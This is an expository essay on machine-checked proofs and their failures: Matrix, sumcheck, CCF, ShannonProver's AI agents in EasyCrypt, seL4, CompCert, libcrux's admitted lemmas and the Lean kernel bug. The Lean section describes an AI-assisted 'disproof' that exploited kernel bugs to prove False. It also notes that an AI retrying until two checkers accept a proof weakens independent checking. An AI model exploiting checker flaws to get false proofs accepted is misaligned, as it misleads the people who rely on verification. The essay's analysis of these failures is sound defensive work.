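Ginesin and Nita-Rotaru (2024) did the third step thoroughly in *The Matrix Reloaded*, a ProVerif analysis of Olm and Megolm, the encryption protocols of the messaging system Matrix. Besides proving security properties, they reproduced known attacks, including one on Megolm from a 2016 audit. They also removed the signatures on pre-keys, which are keys that users upload so that others can message them while they are offline, and found that Matrix then recovers less well after an attacker steals a key. Matrix's specification required the signatures without giving a reason, and this result provides one.

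### Finding out why a proof is stuck

A failed attempt to mechanize a proof does not show that the theorem is false. When the tool can't prove a goal, it helps to ask first whether the goal is true, and to try small cases.

In the voting example, the invariant is that no machine has voted for two different values. Suppose the proof gets stuck where a machine restarts, finds no record of a vote and votes. The user has to show that this machine has not voted before, which is false if it voted and then lost its memory in a crash. If the protocol allows this, the protocol is flawed, and the stuck step outlines an attack. If machines must save each vote to disk before sending it, this can't happen, and the invariant only needs a clause saying that every vote sent is also on disk. The user then has to prove that every kind of step preserves that clause too.

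The lemma can also be too narrow for its own proof. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) met this problem in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, which uses Isabelle. The sumcheck protocol, from 1992, lets a verifier check the claim that a polynomial *p* in *n* variables adds up to *v* over a large grid of inputs. In each round an untrusted prover sends a polynomial *q* in one variable, supposedly the sum of *p* over all the others. The verifier checks that *q* adds up to *v*, then replaces that variable in *p* with a random number *r*. The new claim is that the smaller polynomial adds up to *q*(*r*). Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If *r* can take *F* values, a false claim therefore survives a round with probability at most *d*/*F*, and all the rounds with probability at most

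*nd*/*F*.

Paper proofs usually use induction on the number of variables and assume that each round removes exactly one, but a round can remove more. For example, replacing *x*₁ with *r* = 0 turns *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ into *x*₃, which removes two variables. The induction hypothesis covers only polynomials with exactly *n* − 1 variables, so it doesn't apply, although the theorem is still true. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues first kept this induction, but it required assumptions that ordinary polynomials don't satisfy, such as that a sum contains every variable of both its parts, which can fail when terms cancel. They then used induction on a list of variables that may include some that *p* lacks, and replaced the exact degree with an upper limit. They also showed that ordinary polynomials satisfy their final assumptions. This rules out a contradiction among the assumptions, which would have made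 any statement provable.

If the goal is true and the lemma general enough, the proof may be stuck because of an earlier step. Ma and colleagues describe an AI agent that found the right lemma about a procedure but then replaced the call to the procedure with its code. EasyCrypt accepted the replacement, but the lemma no longer matched anything, and the agent spent 35 minutes on an attempt that could not succeed. The remedy is to undo the proof back to before the replacement.

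Sometimes a paper proof can't be kept as written. The team that mechanized the proof for CMAC, a method of authenticating messages, had to replace part of it with another argument, which gives a looser bound than the one on paper.

### Weeks, months and years

| What people mechanized | Lines | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein: building any permutation from simple swaps | 2,150 (HOL Light) | Part of two weeks |
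| Bernstein: cost of a lattice attack | 9,951 (HOL Light) | About three and a half weeks |
| Bernstein: decoding theorems | 3,632 (Lean) | 15 days |
| Bernstein: the same theorems again | 9,317 (HOL Light) | 12 days |
| MEE-CBC, an encryption method used in older versions of TLS | – | One person-week for the new part of the proof, and one more to extend it to a model of the code |
| CMAC | – | Three person-months |
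| ML-KEM | – | More than ten experts for one or two years |

Bernstein's figures are elapsed time and include time he spent on other things. He concludes that a machine-checked proof is often a manageable amount of work for the person who writes the paper. That person already understands the argument, which anyone else would first have to learn. The work takes much longer when the proof assistant's library lacks the necessary background. For each of two other papers, Bernstein estimates that filling the gaps would take a few months.

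A proof's line count is a poor guide to the effort it took or to what it covers. Bernstein's second proof of the decoding theorems was more than twice as long as the first but took three days less, partly because he copied and pasted a lot. The roughly 6,000 lines for Dilithium cover only attackers without quantum access to the hash function.

### CCF: model checking and tests in place of a proof

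Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger, a record that nobody should be able to alter unnoticed, runs on CCF. CCF uses a modified version of Raft that Raft's proof does not cover, but the team decided against a full proof of it. The software had 63,000 lines of C++ and about 16 changes a week, and any contributor had to be able to keep the checks up to date.

Howard and colleagues instead wrote a specification in TLA+ and searched it with TLC. A complete search was feasible only with tight limits on elections, client requests and membership changes. They therefore also simulated random runs for a fixed time, and made failures rarer so that the system progressed further.

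None of this tests the C++ code, so they also used trace validation. The code's tests record each message and change of role, and TLC checks whether the specification allows any run that fits the record. If it allows none, the code, the specification or the recording is wrong. Setting this up took about two engineer-months, much of it spent extending TLC and tracing mismatches to their cause. Connecting the code to a second, simpler specification, which describes what clients can observe, took about one engineer-week.

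The work exposed six serious bugs. The first five in the table threatened safety and the last one liveness.

| Bug | What could happen | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|
| During a change of membership, the code counted votes against the old and new groups combined | Two leaders at once | 48 hours of exhaustive search on a 128-core machine |
| A leader could make an earlier leader's entries final without adding one of its own | A later leader overwrites a final entry | Comparing the code with the specification; months later, simulation showed that the first repair was also unsafe |
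| A follower's rejection could count as progress | A leader wrongly treats an entry as final | Trace validation, then a 34-state counterexample from simulation |
| An outdated message could trigger a deletion | A follower deletes final entries | Investigating tests that failed trace validation |
| A follower could confirm more entries than it had just received | The leader relies on entries that differ from its own | Work on the previous bug |
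| A machine leaving the group could stop responding too early | The group gets stuck permanently | Simulation, once the specification described departures accurately |

The first bug is easy to reproduce on paper. Suppose a group of machines 1, 2 and 3 is growing to seven. Machines 4 to 7 are a majority of the combined group and can elect a leader without any votes from the original three. Machines 1 and 2, which may not have received the change, are a majority of the original three and can elect another leader. The operators of CCF had always added and removed machines one at a time, so this never happened.

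CCF's existing tests had already triggered the bug that deletes final entries, but they passed because they did not check for it. Trace validation compares every recorded step with the specification, so it can catch violations that no one thought to check for. Howard and colleagues write that they first noticed many of the bugs while writing the specification and aligning it with the code, then used the tools to confirm their suspicions. The results were well worth a few months' work, but they are not a proof. Violations may still occur in longer runs or larger groups, and trace validation covers only what the tests make the code do.

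### ShannonProver and the falling cost of proofs

Howard and colleagues expected that AI might one day change the choice between searching and proving. ShannonProver, from July 2026, suggests that it already has for reductions. A person writes the definitions and the main theorem. An AI agent proposes the intermediate games and lemmas, and other agents try to prove the lemmas in EasyCrypt, one command at a time. Ordinary software lists the known results that apply at each point and starts a new agent when one gets stuck. The agents cannot alter the theorem, and EasyCrypt checks the finished file from scratch, so their mistakes waste time but don't lead EasyCrypt to accept a false proof.

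| Scheme | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption method used in TLS | Prove the main theorem, with no lemmas given | Complete in 5 hours for about $420 |
| MEE-CBC | Prove three theorems, using an existing verified library | All three, with 33 new lemmas, in 23 to 41 minutes each |
| CMAC | Prove the 333 statements in the experts' version | 304 have proofs, five of them the experts' own; 29 are unfinished, including the main theorem |

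Ma and colleagues also assembled a benchmark of more than 1,600 lemmas, including many from the proofs of ML-KEM, SPHINCS+ and Dilithium, and ran controlled tests on 40 of them. A single agent proved every routine lemma but succeeded in only 67% of runs on those that needed an invariant or a game hop. Letting the system start further agents raised that success rate to 90%.

The models may have proved ChaCha20-Poly1305 and MEE-CBC quickly partly because they had seen human proofs of both in training, since EasyCrypt's public examples include them. The CMAC proofs were never public, and the main CMAC theorem remained unproved, but that test also differed in that some of the supporting results lacked proofs. Much of the progress also comes from the models themselves. Claude Opus 5 proved the ChaCha20-Poly1305 theorem in 8 hours without ShannonProver, while the earlier Opus 4.8 failed. Ma and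 colleagues mention other work from 2026 on AI and cryptographic proofs, in which Bas Spitters used generative AI to help formalize reductions in Lean, and Cosler and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to proofs in Tamarin.

An agent using the experts' lemmas can make one pass over the whole ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof in less than a day for about $234, so a team can afford to repeat it whenever the design changes. Experts who knew the CMAC work thought such agents would also have exposed the problems in its paper proof earlier. The definitions, the theorem and the tests of the model still need people. If a mistake in the definitions means the handshake can never finish, an agent may well prove the protocol secure, and EasyCrypt will accept the proof.

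## From verified design to running code: seL4 and CompCert

A programmer can still implement a sound design wrongly, even when the proof about it is correct. Two projects have closed most of this gap between design and code for substantial pieces of software: seL4, an operating system kernel, and CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. In both, researchers developed the software together with its machine-checked proof, so most of the errors they found were in unfinished work. Neither project started from a published paper proof, so neither is a case of a machine check overturning an accepted one, although people sometimes list them as such. The two projects show how many mistakes careful people make on the way from a specification to code, and where mistakes remain when nearly everything has a proof.

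### Refinement

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved everything they could, such as device drivers, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. In 2009 it consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the C code does only what its specification allows.

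Their method was refinement. A detailed description of a system refines an abstract one if everything the detailed system can do is something the abstract one permits. The proof for seL4 connects three descriptions, which differ, for example, in how the kernel chooses the next thread (a running program or part of one):

| Level | Lines | Which thread runs next |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | Any thread that is ready, or the idle thread |
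| Executable specification, translated automatically from a prototype in the language Haskell | 13,000 | The first ready thread in a search from the highest priority to the lowest |
| C code | 8,700 | The same, with pointers, arrays and 32-bit numbers |

To prove that one level refines another, one defines a relation *R* between states that represent the same situation. Let σ be an abstract state and *s* a detailed one. The proof has to show that

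if *R*(σ, *s*) and the detailed system can go from *s* to *s*′, then the abstract system can go from σ to some σ′ with *R*(σ′, *s*′).

By induction, every run of the detailed system then has a matching run of the abstract one. Klein and colleagues connected the C code to the abstract specification through two such proofs, one from the C code to the executable specification and one from the executable specification to the abstract one. User programs in the model can make arbitrary changes to any memory they can access, so the theorem also covers malicious programs.

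Refinement makes later proofs easier. If no run of the abstract specification lets a program change memory without permission, no run of the C code does either. The team could therefore prove this property, called integrity, about the much simpler specification. The proof took 7.4 person-months.

Confidentiality was harder, because refinement does not always preserve it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example. Suppose Alice can read a variable that the specification allows to be 0 or 1. A program that sets this variable to match a secret bit of Bob's refines the specification, since both values are allowed, but it reveals the secret to Alice. The team had to remove such choices from the specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months, almost as much work as the confidentiality proofs.

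### Hundreds of defects, most of them simple

| Where | How the team found the defects | Number | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract and executable specifications | First refinement proof | About half of some 500 changes | Missing checks on input, side effects that broke an invariant, assumptions that were too strong, typos |
| C code | Student projects and a port to another processor, before the C proof began in earnest | 16 | – |
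| C code | Second refinement proof | 144 | Typos, misread specifications, incomplete updates, unhandled exceptions |
| Machine code | Comparison with the C code | No compiler errors | Small disagreements about what C means |

The defect counts for the specifications are rough. The table implies about 250, but slides by Heiser (2009), a member of the team, give about 300.

None of the defects in the C code was deep, because the programmers had worked from a very precise specification whose algorithms already had a proof. But many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active. Most of the code checked for this value, but one part checked for zero instead.

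These figures make verification look slightly better than it is. The 160 defects in the C code are about 18 per thousand lines. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three per thousand for ordinary software, which would be 9 to 26 for a kernel of this size. The team had written the C code in only two person-months and had used it little, so the proof caught errors that other teams would remove by testing before release. Still, typos also made up a surprisingly large share of the defects in the executable specification, which the team had tested relatively well.

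The fast path, a later addition, is better evidence of what tests miss. It is an optimized route through the kernel for common messages between programs. The unverified version needed 224 processor cycles per message. When the team verified it, they found a few defects in rare cases, and the extra checks raised the count to 259 cycles. Further optimization brought it down to 227, three more than the unverified version.

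### Twenty person-years

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| Tools and libraries for the proofs | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| First refinement proof | 8 |
| Second refinement proof | 3 |
| Fast path | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Machine code | 2 |

The first refinement proof took more than twice as long as the second because it had to establish most of the invariants, for example that every reference in the kernel points to an object of the expected type. Each of the over 150 invariants had to hold throughout the kernel. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years, since the tools now exist. AI may reduce this effort further. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues reported in *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026) that AI agents had proved key security properties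 of the messaging app Signal's protocol library at the level of machine code.

Changing verified software can also take a lot of work. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day to program and less than a week to verify. Another change added a single-use permission to reply to a message. It affected less than 5% of the code but broke several invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. For software that changes as often as CCF, model checking and tests can therefore be the better choice.

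### What the seL4 proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. By 2014 the team had replaced this assumption with a tool that compares each function in the compiled kernel with the C version and uses automatic provers to check that they behave alike. This is much better than trusting a whole compiler, though the result is not a single theorem in Isabelle, and a bug in the tool could hide a mismatch. Other assumptions remained:

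- The hardware works as the model describes. Heat, radiation or deliberate tampering can make this false.
- The hand-written assembly code is correct, including the code that saves and restores the processor's registers when it switches between threads.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, including the one that stores recent address translations.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines in 2009, starts the kernel in a correct state.
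- For the security proofs, devices cannot write directly to memory, and whoever sets up the system has given each program the right permissions.

The confidentiality theorem also does not cover timing, so a program that can measure how long operations take may learn something about another program's secrets.

According to the seL4 project's page on its proofs, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, small defects turned up in every class of unverified code in the kernel, even in verified configurations.

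In July 2026, the release notes for seL4 16.0.0 (seL4, 2026) described a critical flaw on 32-bit Arm processors, present in all earlier versions. A program with enough permissions could remove a page of memory from use and then ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on it. The kernel did not check whether the page was still available, so the processor raised a fault and the whole system crashed. A developer's post on the seL4 mailing list describes a similar earlier bug, in which cache maintenance on a read-only page could halt the kernel because seL4 permitted something that the hardware did not.

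The flaw of July 2026 also affected verified configurations, which the release notes attribute to an assumption of the proof. Klein and colleagues had warned in 2009 that this assumption holds only if the kernel uses the operations concerned correctly. The kernel lacked a check that the model of the hardware gave no reason to require. It could therefore crash on a real machine, although the claim that "the kernel can never crash" was true in the model. The record of zero defects depends partly on whether one counts flaws that arise from the proof's assumptions.

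The same release fixed a mistake in the thread-switching code, which the proof also assumes to be correct. The mistake let one thread overwrite another's register. Configurations without a proof had worse problems. On Intel-type processors with a certain virtualization feature, an attacker who controlled both a virtual machine and the program managing it could run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The previous November, seL4 (2025) had reported another critical flaw in such configurations, present since version 4.0.0. A user who reads that "seL4 is verified" should therefore check which configuration the proof covers.

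### seL4 in 2026

The proofs have grown to well over a million lines, according to Heiser, and seL4 runs in military systems and in electric cars made by NIO. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, completed two long-awaited parts in 2026. In June it finished the first correctness proof for the version of seL4 that strictly limits how much processor time each program can use, eight years after researchers described this feature. In August it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

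The proofs still cover only a single processor core, though work is under way on a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the machine-code proof for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. On 64-bit Arm, users still have to trust the compiler.

### CompCert's theorem

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a proof about the original program may not apply to what actually runs. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote most of CompCert in Rocq and proved there that the translation is correct. Suppose that CompCert compiles a program *S* into code *C* without reporting an error, and that *S* never does anything the C language leaves undefined. Then

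every observable behaviour of *C* is a behaviour that the language allows for *S*.

Observable behaviour means the program's input and output and whether it ever stops. CompCert's guarantee is again refinement, with the source program as the specification. For example, C does not fix whether *f*() or *g*() runs first in *f*() + *g*(), so the compiler may choose either order, much as seL4's scheduler may choose any ready thread.

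Both conditions matter. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, just as a consensus protocol that never decides satisfies the usual safety property. The theorem also doesn't cover programs with undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest possible signed integer. Undefined behaviour can be dangerous with any compiler. In Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted code in a sandbox, a routine revision introduced an undefined operation into a safety check, and the compiler replaced the check with an instruction that did nothing.

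### Six processor-years of random programs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues reported an unusually direct test of what such a proof is worth. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each of which ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong.

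This works only if every program has exactly one correct result. The C standard of 1999 lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, in which the compiler may choose. Csmith had to avoid undefined behaviour and make sure that the compiler's choices did not affect a program's result. Much of its 40,000 lines of code served this purpose.

In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including those that companies use for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, treated 1 as greater than 255 when comparing a signed byte with an unsigned one. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reported bugs their highest priority.

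CompCert had bugs too, but they were in parts without a proof. Six involved silent errors in its front end, which reads the source program and works out the types of its values. In one, CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, and so as a very large one. Two others involved large stack frames, the memory that functions use for their variables, on PowerPC processors. CompCert generated instructions containing numbers too big to fit, because its model of the processor left out the limit. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected them. Leroy later extended the proof to cover some of the front-end conversions that had gone wrong.

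Most strikingly, Csmith found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, the part that optimizes programs, although the team spent about six years of processor time looking. It found bugs in that part of every other compiler it tested. CompCert's result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random tester can run out of bugs it can find. Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers or recursive functions, for example. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that after Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more. But the comparison is still informative, because the same tool did find such bugs in the other compilers.

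### Later defects in CompCert

Release notes since then report more errors, again mostly at the edges. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, regularly publishes lists of fixes.

| Release | Defect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.10* (2017) | Large stack frames on Arm led to addresses that were out of range | Faulty assembly code |
| AbsInt's *CompCert 3.5* (2019) | The models of PowerPC and x86 processors each misdescribed a detail | None for users: the code was correct, but the proof used the wrong specification |
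| AbsInt's *CompCert v3.11* | The model of RISC-V mishandled some conversions of "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation | An error in the specification |
| AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) | An internal check failed on Arm functions with many floating-point inputs | Compilation stopped |
| AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* | Type conversions in multi-way branches, and calculations that the compiler performs in advance | Errors in interpreting the source program |

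The first entry closely resembles the PowerPC bugs that Csmith had found six years earlier. The errors in version 3.5 are stranger. On PowerPC, an instruction that uses register 0 as its base address reads it as zero, whatever the register contains. CompCert's model got this rule wrong, so part of the theorem did not describe real PowerPC processors. The compiler still generated code that worked on them, whether by luck or good habits.

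The developers released CompCert 3.17 in February 2026, and in March the project announced that the compiler had qualified for use with a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. For the first time, makers of critical aviation software could claim credit towards certification for using a particular compiler. The project called the qualification a huge effort, even though the compiler already had its proof.

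### Would ordinary testing have found the same defects?

Nobody has tested seL4 exhaustively first and verified it afterwards, so some of these answers are judgements:

| Defect | Ordinary testing | The proof |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and incomplete updates in seL4's C code | Would probably have found most of them | Found them |
| seL4's check for the wrong "no interrupt" value | Would have found it if a test reached that line with no interrupt active | Found it |
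| Side effects that broke an invariant in seL4's design | Would often have missed them, since the damage can appear much later and elsewhere | Found them |
| Rare cases in seL4's fast path | Would probably have missed some | Found them |
| seL4's crash during cache maintenance | Could have found it with a few calls in the right order, but missed it for years | Could not find it |
| Sign errors in CompCert's front end | Found them, using Csmith | Did not cover them |
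| CompCert's wrong processor models in version 3.5 | Could not find them by running compiled programs, which worked | Relied on them |

Testing and proof therefore overlap less than one might expect in the problems they catch. The proofs were most useful for errors that depend on a rare combination of events inside the verified code. Tests of the finished system can expose a false assumption, because they run on the real processor rather than a model of it. The last row needs a third kind of check, which is to run single instructions on real hardware and compare the results with the model.

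The seL4 developers run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. They concentrate on hardware operations that the proof assumes work correctly, on unverified configurations, and on whether the specification describes what users want. Teams with smaller testing budgets could sensibly set the same priorities, starting with the proof's assumptions.

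## Auditing a machine-checked proof

In machine-checked proofs, including those of seL4 and CompCert, any remaining errors are likely to be in the definitions, the code around the verified part, steps that someone assumed instead of proving, the checker, or what people say the proof shows. Auditors can look for most of these errors without following the proof.

### Line-point zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the witness, the secret that makes it true. The protocol should be sound, meaning that a cheating prover can't get a false statement accepted except by extraordinary luck, and zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns nothing about the witness.

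In line-point zero knowledge, the prover hides a secret value *b* in a line with a random slope *a*. The verifier knows one secret point α and the height of the line there,

*v* = *a*α + *b*.

The arithmetic is in a finite field, where numbers wrap around at a large prime. To pass off another value *b*′ as *b*, the prover needs a slope *a*′ that gives the same height at α, so that

α = (*b* − *b*′)/(*a*′ − *a*).

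The prover doesn't know α and would have to guess it. The verifier can't work out *b*, because for every possible *b* there is exactly one slope that fits *v*. But *b* stays hidden only if the slope is random and the prover never reuses it. If the prover uses the same slope for two secrets, then *v*₁ − *v*₂ = *b*₁ − *b*₂, and the verifier learns the difference between them. A model of the protocol must therefore correctly specify who knows which random numbers and when.

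In *Boosting the Performance of High-Assurance Cryptography* (2023), Dittmer, Eldefrawy and colleagues formalized a version of this protocol in EasyCrypt, proved it sound and zero-knowledge, and generated a working program from the formal text. They then made the program up to 3,000 times faster and proved that each optimized version behaved like the original.

Two years later Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025), in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, reported that the program had critical security flaws. Vitor Pereira had worked on the original formalization too. They found three problems:

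- The soundness proof was wrong, and an attacker could make an honest verifier accept false statements.
- The formalization had inherited an inadequate model of zero knowledge, which allowed a verifier to recover the witness.
- The 2022 paper proof on which the formal one was based had a gap in its argument for zero knowledge. On some readings of the protocol and its security claim, a malicious verifier could learn the witness.

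Dittmer and colleagues had listed what users would have to trust: EasyCrypt, the tool that generated the program, the compiler and several libraries. The flaws that Oechsner and colleagues describe could exist even if all of these worked correctly. The proofs about the optimized versions didn't rule out the flaws either, because they showed that those versions behave exactly like the unoptimized program, which was itself insecure.

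Mechanization exposed a gap in a paper proof for Dilithium, but in this case the gap remained after mechanization. The user of a proof assistant has to fill a gap only if the formal definitions make the missing step necessary.

### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked systematically for bugs that verification had missed in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, injected network and disk faults, and checked whether bugs from one system, or from unverified systems, also occurred in the others. They spent more than eight months on this and looked specifically for protocol errors.

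| System | What it implements | Specification | Verification tools | Connecting code | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | A version of Paxos | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | Raft | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | A replicated database with weaker ordering guarantees | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The connecting code links the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar's algorithm assumes that the network delivers each message exactly once, but its connecting code used a network protocol that can duplicate messages. Suppose a user writes "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request", and another user sees the request and posts a reply. If a copy of the first write then arrives late at a third machine, someone reading there sees the reply, but "NA" instead of the request. In Verdi, a user could hide a second command inside a request by adding a line break,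 and later reads returned the wrong values.

Because of two bugs, IronFleet's tools could report an incorrect program as verified. One occurred when the operating system sent the verifier a signal at the wrong moment, and the other when the installed libraries were incompatible.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes, which is impressive because they found that even mature unverified systems had many. They can't rule out having missed some, and three prototypes are a small sample. The bugs they found were concentrated in the specifications, tools and connecting code, which typically came to a few hundred lines. The testing toolkit they built for these parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs, so a modest amount of targeted testing can make up for much of what such proofs leave out.

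### libcrux: proofs that the build skipped

Proof assistants let users *admit* a claim, which means accepting it without proof. This is useful while work is in progress, but an admitted claim can later be mistaken for a proved one. A public dispute in 2026 about the cryptographic library libcrux was partly about whether this had happened. The library comes from the company Cryspen and includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Cryspen had verified many of the library's core modules with the proof assistant F\*, but not all of the code.

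In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on two kinds of machine. The cause was unverified fallback code for processors that lack certain instructions. The following February, *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a post from Nadim Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, criticized Cryspen for fixing this without an announcement and called its marketing "verification theater". Kobeissi had defended the TLS 1.3 analyses after Selfie. The post also described more flaws in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library would reuse nonces, with consequences like those of KRACK.

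Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who had helped discover the triple handshake attack, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that verified software can still have bugs, that libcrux's documentation states which modules have proofs, and that the library was still a pre-release. He took the blame for the fallback code. He also described the record of HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified code. In nine years its developers had twice found errors in its specifications, while users more often found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified C. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that he would be very interested in one that verification should have caught.

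Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* answered with three errors in the ML-KEM specification and proofs:

| Error | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The specification of decompression adds 1664 before dividing by 2ᵈ, instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹ | For *d* = 1, decompressing 0 gives 832; the standard requires 0 |
| The specification of encryption omits a conversion and adds polynomials in two different representations | The specified ciphertext differs from the standard's for nearly every input |
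| A lemma states that certain 12-bit numbers fit into one bit | The lemma is false, since such numbers go up to 4095 |

Fixing these means correcting the specification or the lemma rather than the program, so none gave users a wrong result. But a real proof that the program met the specification would have failed. Symbolic Software explained that the build admitted the relevant modules by default, some because their proofs were slow to check, and that no automated run ever checked the slow ones. A status page nevertheless listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

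Bhargavan wrote that every change to libcrux must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. A build can meet that requirement and still contain admitted modules, because the verifier accepts an admitted module's claims without proof, whether or not they are true.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen flaws in all, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. It finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but large differences in how the two projects document and manage them. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post hostile to Cryspen, Bhargavan told *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories".

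Both firms sell security services, but anyone can check the rounding error by hand without relying on either of them. Bhargavan's general point fits the evidence, since most of the flaws were outside the verified part. His claim about the verified code is harder to defend, unless that code is taken to exclude its specifications and proofs. An admitted false lemma can also be more harmful than a missing one. If the lemma puts a value at no more than 1 and the value is 4095, one can prove anything from the contradiction.

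### The Lean kernel bug

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. But the disproof was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's way of writing a contradiction.

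De Moura (2026) explains the soundness bug in Lean's kernel in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define a type of data by listing the ways to build it. A tree, for instance, can be a label with a list of smaller trees. Because the smaller trees are inside another type, the list, the kernel generates and checks an auxiliary type in which the list is written out. Some types have a parameter that none of their parts uses. Such a parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel did not check it separately, so someone could put a malformed expression there and use it to prove False. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, so the exploit had to send its definition directly to the kernel.

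Nanoda did check that parameter, but the old version had an unrelated bug: it did not check the name of a data structure's type when an expression extracted a field from the structure. The disproof used such an expression in the place that Lean's kernel skipped, so it needed both bugs. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed when the Lean bug was discovered. Lean's developers proposed a fix for the Lean bug an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it after a review.

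*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that the episode showed that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle constructs such data types from a few basic axioms outside its kernel, so a mistake there can't make the kernel accept a contradiction. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. But two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, though, rather than from a proof that anyone had relied on.

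A second checker is therefore worth running, but only if it is up to date and independent of the first. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied that part of the kernel's design. If two independent checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, both should accept only one in a million bad proofs chosen at random. They give less protection against an AI system that keeps trying until both accept its proof, because the proofs it submits are not a random sample.

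By October, Lean came with four additional checkers and a command that runs them all. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one that Claude models wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming errors that would let this checker accept a contradiction, but bugs in Lean's compiler could still affect it. To guard against such bugs, the developers also translated the checker into Rust, which has a different compiler.

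### When the prose and the formal text differ

None of these checkers can check whether the formal theorem matches its authors' prose description. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask when someone says that a proof "is checked in Lean": whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, which axioms the proof uses, and whether a second kernel accepts it.

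Buzzard illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample, even though the statement looks right. Longer statements are much harder to check. One for the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, 290 results came with Lean code. The code for about 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

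Compiling the proof can also be an obstacle. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

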